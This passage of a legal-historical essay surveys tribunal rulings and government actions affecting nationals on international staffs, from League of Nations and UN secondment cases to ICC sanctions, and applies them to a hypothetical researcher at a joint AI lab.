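Ten years later, in *Levcik* (1974), the tribunal applied the definition to a secondment from a government, in a case where a staff member challenged the UN's refusal to renew his fixed-term contract. The UN Administrative Tribunal's *Judgement No. 482*, which decided the case of three Chinese staff members in 1990, repeats the key passages. They require the competent authorities to define the official's status in writing, in documents that specify the conditions of the secondment, particularly its duration. All the parties must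 agree to it. If these conditions are met, the Secretary-General must take the government's decision into account. Otherwise, he "cannot legally invoke a decision of a Government" to justify his action on the person's employment.

The tribunal derived that limit from Article 100. An organization that drops a staff member because a government wants him back is following an outside instruction, unless everyone concerned, including the staff member, agreed beforehand that the government would have a say.

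The test protects a researcher whose secondment exists only on paper or isn't documented at all. It protects her less against a careful government. If her home institute sets out her post, her right of return and the length of her stay in a document that she and the lab both sign, the government gains a recognized say in whether she stays, and she has agreed to it, probably when she was pleased to be going.

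### Romania's objection at the atomic energy agency

*Levcik* left some doubt about how much weight a government's wish could carry. A different court, the International Labour Organization's administrative tribunal, took up that point in *Rosescu v. IAEA* (1980). The tribunal also hears staff cases from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had ended a staff member's fixed-term appointment after Romania objected to extending it.

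Rosescu won compensation because, according to the United Nations headnote, the agency had misused its authority by giving a member state's interests more weight than its own. So the head of an organization may listen to a member state's objection, but he needs a reason of the organization's own to act on it. That rule is hard to enforce because an organization nearly always has some interest in staying on good terms with its members.

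### A secondee who broke with his government

The case of Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet translator who had worked for the UN from 1969 to 1974, showed the limits of *Rosescu*. The Soviet mission recommended him again in 1977, and the UN gave him a five-year contract. According to the pleadings in the International Court of Justice's *Application for Review of Judgement No. 333*, the offer described him as on secondment from the Soviet government, but the letter of appointment he signed did not mention secondment and gave "None" under special conditions. In 1982 Moscow agreed to the UN's request for a further year, and this time his letter of appointment stated that he was on secondment.

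On 8 February 1983 Yakimetz's superior, who had recently recommended him for promotion, told him that the office would like to keep him after December. Yakimetz applied for asylum in the United States the next day and resigned from his Soviet government positions the day after that. The UN then barred him from its headquarters buildings for the rest of his contract, saying that the presence of a man at the centre of a dispute between two member states might be disruptive.

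He asked for an extension or, preferably, a career appointment. He had some basis for asking, since the General Assembly had decided in 1982 that fixed-term staff with five years of good service should receive "every reasonable consideration" for a career appointment. The UN refused. In a letter of 21 December 1983, it told him that he differed from most staff members with comparable records "because your present contract was concluded on the basis of a secondment". Two weeks later the *New York Times* quoted the Secretary-General's executive assistant saying that an extension had required Soviet consent, and that the Soviets had refused.

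The UN Administrative Tribunal ruled against Yakimetz in June 1984. It treated him as on secondment until his contract ended, because only the three parties together could change that arrangement and his resignation did not. He therefore had no legal expectation of an extension. The tribunal found no legal bar to a career appointment, but it inferred that the Secretary-General had given the matter reasonable consideration and decided against him. It criticized the Secretary-General for not saying so plainly at the time.

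The United States argued to the International Court of Justice that this made little sense. It said that if a secondment depends on the right to go back, it ends when the official gives up that right, as Yakimetz had done on 10 February. It added that even a valid secondment does not imply a promise by the organization to get the lending government's consent before employing the person afterwards. Both arguments seem right under the definition in *Higgins*. A government can refuse to extend a secondment, but the secondment ends once the official has resigned from government service.

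The International Court of Justice nevertheless left the judgment standing in May 1987. Its press summary, *The Court gives its Advisory Opinion on an Application for Review* (1987), records that the judges agreed unanimously that the tribunal had not failed to exercise its jurisdiction. By eleven votes to three, they also found that it had not erred on a question of law relating to the Charter. The majority did not think its role was to retry the case, and it accepted the tribunal's finding that the Secretary-General had properly considered Yakimetz.

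The *Yakimetz* opinion is therefore weak support for a government veto. In the proceedings, the Secretary-General conceded that secondment had been no legal obstacle to a career appointment. He also told the court that no staff member on a fixed-term contract, seconded or not, has a contractual duty to maintain a relationship with a national government. A break with the government would not in itself be grounds for dismissal. After *Yakimetz*, a government can decline to renew a secondment but has no right to stop the organization from hiring the same person directly.

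Schwebel objected that the UN had acted as though such a right existed. He found no evidence for the tribunal's inference that the UN had considered Yakimetz for a career post. The December letter suggested that it had not, and the UN never answered a formal application that he made in January 1984. It is also hard to believe that the UN was seriously considering him for a career while barring him from its cafeteria. Schwebel reasoned that if the Secretary-General let the Soviet position decide the matter, he breached the second half of Article 100(1) by in effect ceding his responsibility to a government. On the facts, Schwebel's reading is more convincing than the majority's. Judges Jennings and Evensen also dissented.

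The Canadian government had submitted to the court that a member state's views may be a relevant factor in a decision about one of its nationals, but cannot be the only one. If the UN turned someone down solely because his government would not consent, it would be breaching Articles 100 and 101.

The tribunal had also suggested that Yakimetz's actions raised a question about his suitability. It relied on a "widely held belief" that officials who break their ties with their own country no longer meet the conditions for UN employment. The court traced this belief to remarks by some delegates in 1953 that the General Assembly had never adopted. Schwebel thought a change of nationality could even count in an official's favour, if he made it to escape his government's instructions.

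The UN did not always object when seconded staff left their government's service. Araim, an Iraqi, joined the UN on secondment in 1978 and then resigned from his government. The UN extended his contract in 1981 and made him permanent in 1985, according to the UN Administrative Tribunal's *Judgement No. 533* (1991). The judgment mentions no objection from the Iraqi government, which may be why his transition went smoothly.

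Araim's later case shows how one state's use of temporary staff can affect other staff. In 1990 he wanted a senior post held by a retiring Ukrainian official. A General Assembly resolution let the UN replace a departing official with someone of the same nationality if their state mainly used fixed-term contracts, so that the state would not lose representation. The UN interviewed four Ukrainians and chose one. The tribunal accepted that the UN could use this procedure, but awarded Araim $5,000 because the procedure had left him no real chance of getting the post. A joint lab with a similar rule would in effect let a government keep a post after the first occupant went home.

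### The three Chinese verbatim reporters

Rong Qiu, Kefu Zhou and Jiping Yao wrote the word-for-word records of speeches in Chinese at UN headquarters. They had trained on a UN course at the Beijing Institute of Foreign Languages, passed the UN's competitive examination and started work in September 1984 on five-year contracts. Each letter of appointment stated that the holder was "on secondment from the Government of China". Their supervisors rated them very good or better and promoted them in 1986.

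In May and June 1989 their department recommended all three for probationary appointments, the usual step towards a career. The recommendations went no further. On 10 August a personnel officer wrote on one of the memos that the UN would instead ask China for a two-year extension, and it did so the next day. On 23 August the Chinese mission replied that its government agreed to an extension only until 31 December, and that it would recommend a successor for each man.

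The three gave their own explanation in a letter to the Secretary-General that December. They wrote that six Chinese reporters had joined the unit at the same time and that China was letting the other three stay. The difference, they said, was that Qiu, Zhou and Yao had refused China's repeated demands for their salaries. Qiu and Yao had also taken part in protests over the Chinese government's treatment of the student demonstrations in Beijing. All three said they feared what would happen if they went home. They offered to resign, or had already resigned, from any government post they might hold, though Yao said he was not aware of holding one.

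That autumn, officials from the Chinese mission telephoned the UN's director of staff administration and sought him out in conference rooms. They repeated that Chinese language staff should continue to rotate. Nobody kept a record of these conversations. On 12 December the director told the three men that the UN could not offer them new appointments, and extended their contracts to the end of January so that they could make plans.

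When they asked for reasons, the UN said that Chinese delegates were the main users of the service and had to be confident that the staff would report their statements fairly. It also said that political animosity between colleagues would make the unit unworkable, and that ending the rotation system might endanger the Beijing course, which the UN relied on for recruits.

In May 1990 the UN Administrative Tribunal rejected all of the UN's arguments. No colleague or delegate had complained about the three men, so the UN was disciplining them for misconduct it only imagined they might commit. The tribunal called the risk to the training course "pure speculation", especially as the UN's own department had wanted to keep six Chinese reporters.

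The tribunal's central finding was that secondment is "an objective situation", which neither the UN nor a government can create by using the word. The UN could produce no agreement with China and no document describing the men's posts at home or the terms on which they would return to them. The men may have had no such posts. Zhou had gone straight from university to the institute, Yao's last employer was an agricultural college in Shanghai, and Qiu had left an export company in 1978. The UN should not have asked for China's permission to renew the contracts, or complied when China withheld it. Its reasons for refusing to renew them were incompatible with Article 100.

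The tribunal reached the same result on the career appointments. It accepted that the Secretary-General may consult governments before appointing someone, and that a rotation system is lawful if it uses proper secondments. But such a system must not rule out career appointments, and the Secretary-General had breached the Charter by yielding to China's view that it did. On this reasoning, a state cannot permanently bar its nationals from career appointments, even if it seconds them properly.

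The three won the strongest remedy available, but it did not guarantee their jobs. The tribunal cancelled the refusal and decided that they should have career appointments from 1 February 1990. Under its statute, however, the Secretary-General had 30 days to choose to pay them instead. The tribunal set this payment at three years' net base salary for each man, a year more than its normal maximum, because of the ordeal the UN had put them through. The judgment came before that choice, so it does not show whether they went back to work.

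Winning also took time they could hardly spare, because their permission to live in the United States expired automatically when they left the UN's service. They had asked the tribunal's president to put them on unpaid leave during the case so that they could stay in the country lawfully, but he refused. A researcher at a joint lab could have the same problem if her residence permit depended on her contract. Her government could then end both by declining to extend her secondment.

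### Demands for part of the salary

The tribunal never decided whether China could demand its nationals' pay. The men sought reimbursement from the UN's Tax Equalization Fund, which compensates staff whose governments tax their UN income, for money they had handed over to the Chinese mission. But they raised this claim with the Secretary-General only in March 1990, after filing their case, so the tribunal could not hear it. The Secretary-General was then studying deductions from staff pay, and supplements to it, with the International Civil Service Commission and member states.

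Deductions reduce an official's pay and supplements add to it, but both make her actual income depend on her government. A government that collects part of her pay also learns each month whether she is still cooperating, and can take a missed payment as an early warning that she may refuse something more serious. This is presumably why the Secretary-General objected in the 1980s to levies on his staff's salaries.

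A demand for salary fits better under Article 100(2), at least if the government uses payment as a test of loyalty, because it is not obviously an instruction about how to do the job. Qiu, Zhou and Yao were unusual in having refused a direct demand from their home government and then lost its consent to stay. The tribunal did not need to decide whether the refusal had caused the loss, because it was enough that the Secretary-General had unlawfully deferred to China.

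### No tribunal has ruled on an intelligence demand

None of these cases tested a demand for intelligence. The judgments don't record anyone asking Higgins or the Chinese reporters for secrets. Yakimetz's case came closer, because he alleged that he was trying to avoid instructions from his government. Schwebel noted that the allegation had some evidence behind it and that nobody had denied it, but neither the tribunal nor the majority of the court made a finding on it.

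The judgments are also about organizations, because an administrative tribunal cannot rule on what a state does. They therefore don't protect a seconded official from her home state, which is where she most needs protection. If she refuses a request from an intelligence officer, completes her three years and returns to a worse post at her institute, the lab has done nothing wrong and she has no claim against it.

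The most important open question is what happens when an employee on a genuine secondment refuses her government's request for information. Suppose the researcher's secondment is properly documented. She declines to describe the lab's newest model, and her government then tells the lab that it does not agree to another year. Under *Levcik*, the lab's director must take that decision into account. The researcher cannot use the Chinese reporters' best argument, that they had never been on secondment.

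She would still have a respectable argument. The tribunal in the Chinese case held that the Secretary-General may never take a decision contrary to Article 100, and this limit should apply whether or not the secondment is valid. If a director knows that a government is withdrawing its consent in order to punish an employee for keeping her oath, and lets her go solely because of that withdrawal, he is helping to enforce an outside instruction. Offering her a contract of her own would be safer, and *Yakimetz* indicates that nothing in the secondment would prevent it.

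Punishment would be hard to prove, because governments do not usually announce it, and China spoke only of rotation. Jerome Ackerman, one of the three judges in 1990, could not say that the affair was connected with the men's humanitarian pleas, but he added a declaration that even the appearance of a possible connection was regrettable, "to put it mildly".

These precedents are also old. The tribunal considered secondment again in *Rebizov* (1994). According to the UN headnote, the issues were whether a secondment was valid and the staff member's right to be evaluated for an extension "solely on objective grounds". The UN replaced the tribunal with a two-level system in 2009. The UN's current staff regulations give fixed-term staff no expectation of renewal or conversion, however long they have served, so a secondee could no longer rely on the five-year rule as Qiu, Zhou and Yao did. The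 argument from Article 100 does not depend on that rule and is as strong as it was in 1990.

### American and European arrangements

A home government's power over a secondee depends on who pays her, who can recall her, and whether she has a right to return to her old job. American law sets these terms for federal employees in two quite different ways.

The first is a detail, which US law defines as a loan without a change of position. An agency can detail an employee to an international organization for up to five years, with a possible extension of three more if the President finds it in the national interest. She keeps her pay, seniority and benefits at the agency, which may charge the organization for her services or lend her for free. Since the agency made the assignment, it can presumably end it at any time. An American on detail who refused a request from her home agency would therefore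 be refusing the employer that still pays her.

A transfer changes more, because the organization then employs and pays the employee. She needs her agency head's consent to go. She can keep her federal retirement and insurance coverage if she and the organization make the contributions. By statute, the agency must re-employ her within 30 days of her application if she leaves the organization within five years, or a shorter period that the agency set when it consented, and applies within 90 days. It must return her to her former position or place her in one of like seniority, status and pay.

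This is much better protection than a promise from a friendly manager. The agency can still leave the official worse off, because two jobs of equal rank can differ greatly in interest, and a job that requires a security clearance is useless to someone who has lost hers.

The European Union has rules for seconded national experts, who come mostly from the civil services of member states. *Council Decision (EU) 2015/1027* (2015) set such rules for the secretariat of the Council of the European Union, and the *Decision of the High Representative of the Union for Foreign Affairs* (2014) did so for the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service. Under such rules, the expert must act solely in the interests of the EU body and take no instructions from outside it. She still remains in the service of her national employer, which keeps paying her salary and social security, while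 the EU adds allowances.

The employer can normally end the secondment early by giving notice, or without notice if its essential interests require it. A state could easily argue that its essential interests include finding out what a shared laboratory is building. The EU limits its own risk by generally not letting seconded experts commit the institution on their own. This helps prevent biased decisions, but it would not stop a researcher from taking what she knows with her.

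The organization and the home state can also arrange extensions without going through the official. In a recent case at the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, the secondment began in April 2018 under a one-year agreement between the Council and the official's home state. They amended the agreement three times, extending the secondment until April 2022. When the Council wanted another year, its personnel department sent the proposal to the state's ambassador.

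The EU arrangement leaves the home state the most power, because the home employer pays the expert's salary, controls the post she will return to and has a written right to recall her at once. An American detail leaves the state almost as much. A government secondment to the UN leaves it less, since the official has a UN contract, a UN salary and access to a tribunal, although the Chinese reporters' experience shows how a determined government can claw back the salary. An American transfer leaves the state the least power, because the agency has no continuing contract with the employee and owes her a job by law.

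A career appointment gives the home employer no hold over a scientist, but few scientists would take one at a new laboratory that might close in five years. For a researcher who wants to go home afterwards, the choice between a detail and a transfer may therefore matter more than anything in her oath. She will probably have to choose before she has met anyone from the lab, on a form her own government drafted.

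## How have governments used their own law against nationals on international staffs?

Governments have used their own law to decide which of their nationals may join an international staff, to force some of them out, and occasionally to imprison them. In the best-known cases, governments did not openly demand the organization's secrets. Staff who reached a court often won, but most had already lost their jobs, and winning seldom got them reinstated.

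### Italy's law of 1927

Fascist Italy was probably the first state to pass a law on its nationals' work for international bodies, in 1927. Under a 1912 law, an Italian could already lose his citizenship if he took a job with a foreign government and ignored an order from Rome to leave it. The 1927 law also covered jobs at the League of Nations. Histories of the League usually describe it as requiring Italians to get their government's permission to take a post there and to resign if the government told them to.

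The law did not order Italian officials to report to Rome, but such an order was hardly necessary. An official whose government can end his career at any moment has a strong reason to please it and can usually guess how. A researcher on secondment is in much the same position if her institute can recall her early.

The League seems never to have challenged Italy's law directly. Drummond already regularly consulted governments before appointing their nationals, and in 1927 he accepted as an under-secretary-general Giacomo Paulucci di Calboli, who had run Mussolini's office at the foreign ministry. When a League committee studied the staff's independence in 1930, its German and Italian members dissented, arguing that senior officials inevitably reflected their countries' political interests. In 1932 the League introduced a written declaration of loyalty, in which officials promised to take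 no instructions from governments. The declaration made their promise more solemn but imposed no duty on Italy, which kept its law.

Italy therefore succeeded. A UN member that used such a law today to order a national to resign would have trouble reconciling the order with Article 100(2), which this experience helped to produce.

### The American loyalty inquiries

In 1952 the United States used ordinary investigative powers against its nationals at the UN. A Senate subcommittee on internal security and a federal grand jury in New York summoned American staff members and asked whether they were, or had been, Communists. Several refused to answer, citing their Fifth Amendment right not to give evidence against themselves. Functional immunity gave them little protection because most of the questions concerned their private politics.

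Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, was in a weak position. The United States paid more than a third of the UN's budget, and since 1949 the State Department had given him its opinion of American staff and candidates under a confidential arrangement. He dismissed temporary staff who had refused to answer, and asked three lawyers, an American, a Briton and a Belgian, what to do about the permanent ones. This Commission of Jurists advised in November 1952 that refusing to answer questions about espionage or subversion made a person unsuitable for UN employment. Lie then dismissed the permanent staff who still refused. In December the grand jury announced that a large group of disloyal Americans had infiltrated the UN, but it indicted none of them.

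President Truman turned the commission's advice into a standing procedure on 9 January 1953, eleven days before he left office. The preamble to the Office of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 10422* (1953) cites the commission's view that the Secretary-General should not employ any American whom he had reasonable grounds to believe was engaged, or likely to engage, in subversion against the United States. It also cites the commission's advice that all members should recognize the Secretary-General's independence in choosing staff. Truman tried to satisfy both by having the US government investigate and the Secretary-General decide.

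The procedure began when the Secretary-General sent the State Department the name of an American employee or candidate. Under the order as amended, officials checked the files of the FBI, the civil service, military intelligence and any other agency they thought appropriate. If they found "derogatory" information, the FBI carried out a full field investigation. The case then went to the International Organizations Employees Loyalty Board, which President Eisenhower added to the scheme in June 1953. The board offered a hearing and judged whether there was a reasonable doubt about the person's loyalty to the US government. The Secretary of State passed its opinion to the Secretary-General, who did not have to follow it.

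The person under investigation was promised a hearing, but the board could withhold evidence on security grounds, and the State Department could pass derogatory information to the Secretary-General at any stage, even before the person had seen or answered it. Other organizations to which the United States belonged could join the scheme by agreement. Lie also let the FBI question and fingerprint American staff inside UN headquarters. Hammarskjöld, who succeeded him in April 1953, ended this later that year.

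### The tribunal awards and the opinions of 1954 and 1956

Twenty-one of the dismissed staff took their cases to the UN Administrative Tribunal, which ruled for eleven of them in August 1953. It held that a permanent official who relied on a constitutional right before an American inquiry had not committed serious misconduct against the UN. It ordered the UN to reinstate four of the eleven. Hammarskjöld declined, and the tribunal awarded them compensation instead. The eleven awards totalled about $180,000.

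The United States objected to paying the tribunal's awards, and some members argued that the General Assembly could refuse because it had created the tribunal. The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, which ruled in July 1954, by nine votes to three, that the Assembly had no right to refuse. The Court reasoned that the tribunal was a genuine court, not an advisory committee, so its judgments bound the UN. Congress resolved that no American money should go towards the awards, so the Assembly paid them from a special fund. In 1955 the Assembly created a procedure for reviewing the tribunal's judgments, which Yakimetz later used without success.

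The 1954 opinion is valuable to any organization's staff because it prevents member states from cancelling a judgment they dislike by withholding the money. But it settled only the effect of the awards, not whether the dismissals were lawful or how far a state may go in questioning its nationals.

In 1954 a US loyalty board sent questionnaires to Americans at UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific organization in Paris, and summoned some of them to hearings there. Several refused to take part. UNESCO's director-general, Luther Evans, himself an American, decided that their refusal was inconsistent with the standards of integrity he had to uphold, and did not renew their fixed-term contracts.

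The International Labour Organization's administrative tribunal ruled for four of the UNESCO staff members in 1955. It accepted that an organization normally has wide discretion over renewing contracts, but held that Evans, UNESCO's director-general, could not use it to punish someone for refusing to cooperate with an inquiry by his own government. The tribunal reasoned that the head of an organization who helps carry out one member's policy in this way neglects his duty to be independent toward all members. UNESCO's executive board asked the International Court of Justice whether the tribunal had the power to decide the cases. In October 1956 the court said, by ten votes to three, that it did, and that the judgments could no longer be challenged.

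The UNESCO judgments are probably the best precedent for the researcher at a joint AI lab, at least against her employer. The UNESCO staff members refused a direct request from their home state, lost their contracts for it, and won. Three Chinese verbatim reporters at the UN also won 35 years later, on different grounds. The board had asked the UNESCO staff only about themselves, and nothing in UNESCO's rules prevented them from answering questions about their politics. A demand for the lab's model weights should be an easier case, because the lab's own rules would forbid the researcher to comply. Her case is weaker in one respect, because she is on secondment and they were not. Her government could refuse to extend a valid secondment, while theirs had no recognized say in the renewal of their contracts.

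None of these rulings bound the US government, which continued its loyalty checks for another three decades.

### How American courts struck down the loyalty order

In 1970 the FBI and the State Department investigated David Ozonoff, a doctor who specialized in international health, for several months before he could spend half a year writing a monograph for the World Health Organization (WHO). They found no reasonable doubt about his loyalty. When he applied to WHO again, it would not consider him until he submitted to another check. WHO had made this arrangement with the United States in 1953, and apparently with no other country. Ozonoff sued the American officials who ran it.

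In *Ozonoff v. Berzak*, the federal appeals court in Boston ruled for Ozonoff. Breyer (1984) wrote for the court that the loyalty order violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The order listed advocacy of "revolution" or sedition among the grounds for doubting someone's loyalty, so an American who wanted a WHO job would avoid lawful political speech. The government replied that the order only listed factors officials might consider, and that WHO could hire him regardless. The court was not persuaded, because a sensible applicant would still treat the list as a guide to what not to say.

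The government also relied on the President's authority over foreign affairs. Breyer answered that Ozonoff was a doctor seeking to do technical work for an organization that fights disease, not to represent the United States, so the government had less interest in his loyalty than in that of defence plant workers.

That comparison could be a problem for an American scientist at a joint AI lab. Her work would also be technical, but the government could plausibly argue that a lab developing advanced AI is more like a defence plant than a health agency. The court's objection to vague questions about political beliefs would still help her, but she might have no constitutional grounds to challenge a narrow check for past espionage, limited to people with access to the model weights.

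William Hinton, a Pennsylvania farmer and the author of several books on China, worked as a consultant on a grasslands project in Inner Mongolia for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). The US government cleared him in 1980, 1981 and 1982. In 1983 his clearance did not arrive, so the FAO made him no offer, and he returned to the same project as an employee of China. He sued early in 1984 and received his clearance about a week after the first court conference.

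Hinton continued the case anyway. In *Hinton v. Devine*, Troutman (1986) found that the government could not lawfully enforce any part of the order, and barred the government from using it. The order never defined "loyalty" or "derogatory information", so each investigator had to decide what the terms meant. It also allowed officials to send damaging claims to an employer before the employee could answer them, which the judge considered a denial of due process.

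The government had insisted that the loyalty reports were only advice, but evidence in the case suggested that organizations gave them more weight than that. The FAO told Hinton that it could not complete his appointment without a report. Troutman quoted congressional testimony about the programme in the early 1960s, in which an official said that only one person had been dismissed on loyalty grounds, but that in "many instances" organizations had decided not to select someone for that reason. A government may therefore shape an international staff with few dismissals, and rejected candidates may never find out why they were turned down.

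In defending the programme, the government's lawyers described all Americans on international staffs as "de facto" representatives of the United States. They called Hinton an "author of political propaganda who resides on a one-man farm", and argued that clearances kept an organization from wrongly assuming that such a man would represent American interests on a "balanced" team. An international civil servant is not supposed to represent any country's interests, so this argument contradicted Article 100 more openly than the executive order did. Troutman rejected the argument on the ground that the government was trying to keep out citizens whose politics it disliked.

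Neither court decided whether a President may regulate Americans' employment by international organizations, because the order failed for other reasons. Troutman told the government that a new programme would have to be much narrower and better explained. A future administration could therefore try again, preferably with a statute to support it.

Little of the original programme remains in practice. The Office of the Federal Register still publishes the order, with amendments up to 1978 and no note that any President revoked it. But the 1986 injunction covered all of it, and the United States does not appear to have resumed general loyalty checks on its nationals at the UN. The government can still question many of the same people through security clearances.

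### Interpol's president

China detained Meng Hongwei, the president of Interpol, without an inquiry by Interpol or a hearing before an independent court. Meng had led the international police organization, which is based in Lyon, as president since November 2016 while remaining a vice-minister of public security in Beijing. He flew to China in late September 2018 and stopped answering messages, and his wife reported him missing to the French police.

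On 7 October 2018 the Chinese authorities announced that Meng Hongwei, the president of Interpol, was under investigation, and Interpol received his resignation, effective immediately, the same day. A Chinese law adopted that March allows anti-corruption investigators to hold public officials for up to six months without charge, outside the ordinary criminal process. The Communist Party expelled Meng in March 2019. He pleaded guilty to taking bribes worth about $2 million, and in January 2020 a court in Tianjin sentenced him to thirteen and a half years in prison. His wife maintains that the case was political.

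Interpol had asked China for information about Meng, but it accepted his resignation and elected a successor in November. Its secretary general, Jürgen Stock, treated the investigation as China's sovereign decision. Interpol had little legal ground to protest. The 1946 Convention did not protect Meng because Interpol is not part of the UN, and China was accusing him of taking bribes as a Chinese official.

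Meng was not strictly an international civil servant, because Interpol's presidency is a part-time elected office and the secretary general runs the staff. But Interpol's constitution requires members of its executive committee to represent the organization, not their countries. Meng was trying to do that while holding a senior post in a government that expects obedience. When the party expelled him, its accusations included refusing to carry out decisions of its central leadership. It did not specify the decisions, which may have had nothing to do with Interpol, and there is no public evidence that he refused a request for Interpol's data.

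The case matters to secondees mainly because Meng was detained in China. The Chinese authorities could not lawfully have arrested him in France. Once he was in China, they could hold him, obtain his resignation and choose charges that gave the organization no grounds to intervene. A joint AI lab would face the same problem if one of its researchers failed to return from home leave and her government announced that she was under investigation for misusing research funds at her old institute.

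### Yemeni staff of the United Nations

The Houthi movement, which controls Sanaa and much of northern Yemen, has detained UN staff on a much larger scale, holding some since 2021. In June 2024 it arrested more than a dozen Yemenis who worked for UN agencies, along with many staff of aid groups, and said it had uncovered an American and Israeli spy network. It made further arrests in January 2025. A World Food Programme employee died in custody in February 2025. After an Israeli air strike killed the Houthi prime minister that August, Houthi forces raided UN offices and detained more people. The UN counted 59 of its staff in detention that autumn and 73 by early 2026.

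The Houthis argue that immunity does not cover espionage, and as a general statement this is the rule that the American court applied to Enger and Chernyayev in 1978. But those two men had lawyers and a public trial, and the FBI had caught them collecting secrets. The UN rejects the accusations against its staff in Yemen, and for long periods it could not visit them. If the International Court of Justice's reasoning in the Malaysian case applied, there would be a strong presumption in favour of the Secretary-General's view that the staff had acted in their official capacity. Houthi courts have given that view no visible weight. In December 2025 the UN reported that the Houthis had referred some of its staff to a special criminal court.

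The UN suspended its work in the Houthi stronghold of Saada in February 2025, after several arrests there. Later that year it moved its senior coordinator from Sanaa to Aden, which the recognized government holds. These steps protected staff who were still free and put some pressure on the Houthis, who need the aid. But they did not free most of the detainees, and they hurt the people the UN was helping.

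Most states do not recognize the Houthis as Yemen's government, so this is not strictly a case of a home state using its law. That makes little difference to the detainees, because the authority that controls their home territory accused them of serving foreign powers. The evidence it presented apparently included ordinary contact with foreign colleagues and donors. In October 2025 Houthi forces also confined fifteen foreign UN staff to a compound in Sanaa, but soon let them move again, and many left the country. The UN could not easily send its Yemeni employees to another country.

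A joint AI lab would probably not put its main site in such a place. But its staff would have colleagues and families in many countries, and a government that wanted to discourage its nationals from working at the lab could accuse one of them of passing secrets to it. China's security laws define espionage broadly, which would make this charge fairly easy to bring.

### Sanctions that made the job a crime

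The American campaign against the International Criminal Court (ICC) has created the clearest conflict so far between a home state's law and an international official's duties. The court tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, and the United States has never joined it. On 6 February 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14203, which allows the government to impose financial sanctions on foreigners who take part in certain ICC cases. According to the *International Criminal Court-Related Sanctions Regulations*, issued by the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, the President determined that "any effort" by the court to investigate or prosecute protected persons was an extraordinary threat to national security. The protected persons are mainly Americans and nationals of certain allies, including Israel, whose prime minister is the subject of an ICC arrest warrant.

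The first person on the list was Karim Khan, then the court's chief prosecutor. Sanctions freeze whatever a listed person owns in the United States and forbid Americans to provide services to that person. An American who violates the sanctions risks up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, according to Human Rights Watch.

An American lawyer on the staff of ICC prosecutor Karim Khan provided a service to a sanctioned person by preparing a case. US law threatened him with prison for doing the work he had promised to do, though it did not require him to tell Washington anything. The court's founding treaty also forbids members of the prosecutor's office to act on outside instructions, so he could arguably break that rule by dropping an investigation because the President had made it unlawful. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that the court's lawyers had warned American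 employees that they might be arrested if they went home to see their families, and that six senior officials had left over the sanctions.

Eric Iverson, an American army veteran who had worked as an ICC prosecutor since 2010, challenged the order in the federal court in Washington that month. He led the investigations in Darfur, including the genocide case against Omar al-Bashir, Sudan's former president, and the United States had supported that work for years. Little more than a week after he sued, the Treasury gave him a licence to continue, according to Just Security's *New International Criminal Court Sanctions and the Threat to U.S. Democracy*, an August 2026 survey of the litigation. His case therefore ended without a ruling.

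A plaintiff in one of the other suits wrote the survey, and she presents the licence as a sign that the government doubted its own case. She may be right, but the licence also helped the government by preventing a court from deciding whether an American has a right to work for an international organization that the President has sanctioned. Iverson kept his job by permission, which the government can generally withdraw.

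Other American prosecutors have had similar help. OFAC's *License No. ICC-EO14203-1370890-1*, which expires on 30 June 2027, authorizes certain dealings by members of an association of international prosecutors that applied in April 2025. Such a licence can be more useful than a lawsuit to someone preparing for a trial, but it makes continued service depend on a decision by the home state. In that respect it resembles the permission that Italy required in 1927, though the American licence is an exception to a ban and not a rule for all international staff.

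### The rulings that protect outside advisers

The Americans who won their cases against Executive Order 14203 in 2025 did not work for the International Criminal Court. In *Smith v. Trump*, two human rights advocates sued so that they could keep helping the ICC prosecutor's office. In July 2025, Judge Nancy Torresen of the federal court in Maine temporarily barred the government from enforcing the order against them. She found that the order probably restricted much more speech than any security interest could justify.

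Twelve days later, Judge Jesse Furman in New York issued a permanent injunction in *Rona v. Trump*. The plaintiffs were two law professors who had trained and advised ICC staff and submitted legal briefs supporting the court, according to SDNY Blog's *Judge Furman Permanently Enjoins Executive Order Penalizing Providing Services to Sanctioned Persons*. Furman found that the ban depended on the content of their speech, because they could say anything about the court unless it benefited the prosecutor. The government therefore needed very strong reasons for the ban, and he found its evidence inadequate. He noted that a court had already found the same wording probably unconstitutional in a first-term Trump order that President Biden later revoked.

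Both rulings protected only the people who had sued, and Executive Order 14203 remained in force for everyone else. Two American advocacy groups sued in July 2026, after asking the Treasury whether their planned work was lawful and getting no reply. Furman later barred the government from applying sanctions to two US-based human rights organizations, apparently the same ones, and cited the professors' case, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge bars sanctions on human rights orgs for working with ICC*. On 11 August four more organizations, including Human Rights Watch, asked the New York court to strike down the whole sanctions regime.

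American employees of the ICC could use much of this reasoning. A prosecutor who drafts an indictment is producing legal analysis, as the professors were, and it would be strange if the Constitution protected an occasional adviser but not someone who does the same work daily. The government would probably answer that employment also involves managing staff, handling evidence and collecting a salary, and that it may regulate those activities even if they involve some speech. No court has decided the question.

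The argument would be even weaker for an American researcher if her government imposed similar sanctions on a joint AI lab. She could say that writing papers and advising colleagues is speech, but training a model on the lab's computers is harder to describe that way. A judge might also be more willing to accept a security justification for restricting work on advanced AI than for restricting legal advice to a court.

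### Foreign judges and a UN expert

People the government has sanctioned directly have had less success so far than Americans who want to help them. Francesca Albanese, an Italian lawyer, is the UN's special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories. She is an expert on mission, as Mazilu was when Romania tried to stop his report. The United States sanctioned her in July 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, she had published a report that month accusing American companies, including Lockheed Martin and Caterpillar, of contributing to what she called apartheid.

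UN rules prevented Albanese from suing in her own name, so her husband and daughter, who are American citizens, sued in February 2026. Judge Richard Leon ruled for them in May. On 15 June the federal appeals court in Washington suspended his order. The ACLJ, an advocacy group that had supported the government in the case, celebrated the decision in *DC Circuit Allows Sanctions Against Anti-Israel UN Official To Go Into Effect*. Two of the appeal judges indicated that the First Amendment might not protect a foreigner acting abroad. In August the appeal was still pending and the sanctions were in force.

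If the final decision follows that view, the constitutional protection of a joint lab's staff will depend on their nationality. An American adviser could rely on the First Amendment, while a French colleague in Geneva could lose access to her bank account for giving the same advice. Her status as an international official might not help much, because the 1946 Convention protects UN experts from legal process, and a government can impose sanctions without taking anyone to court.

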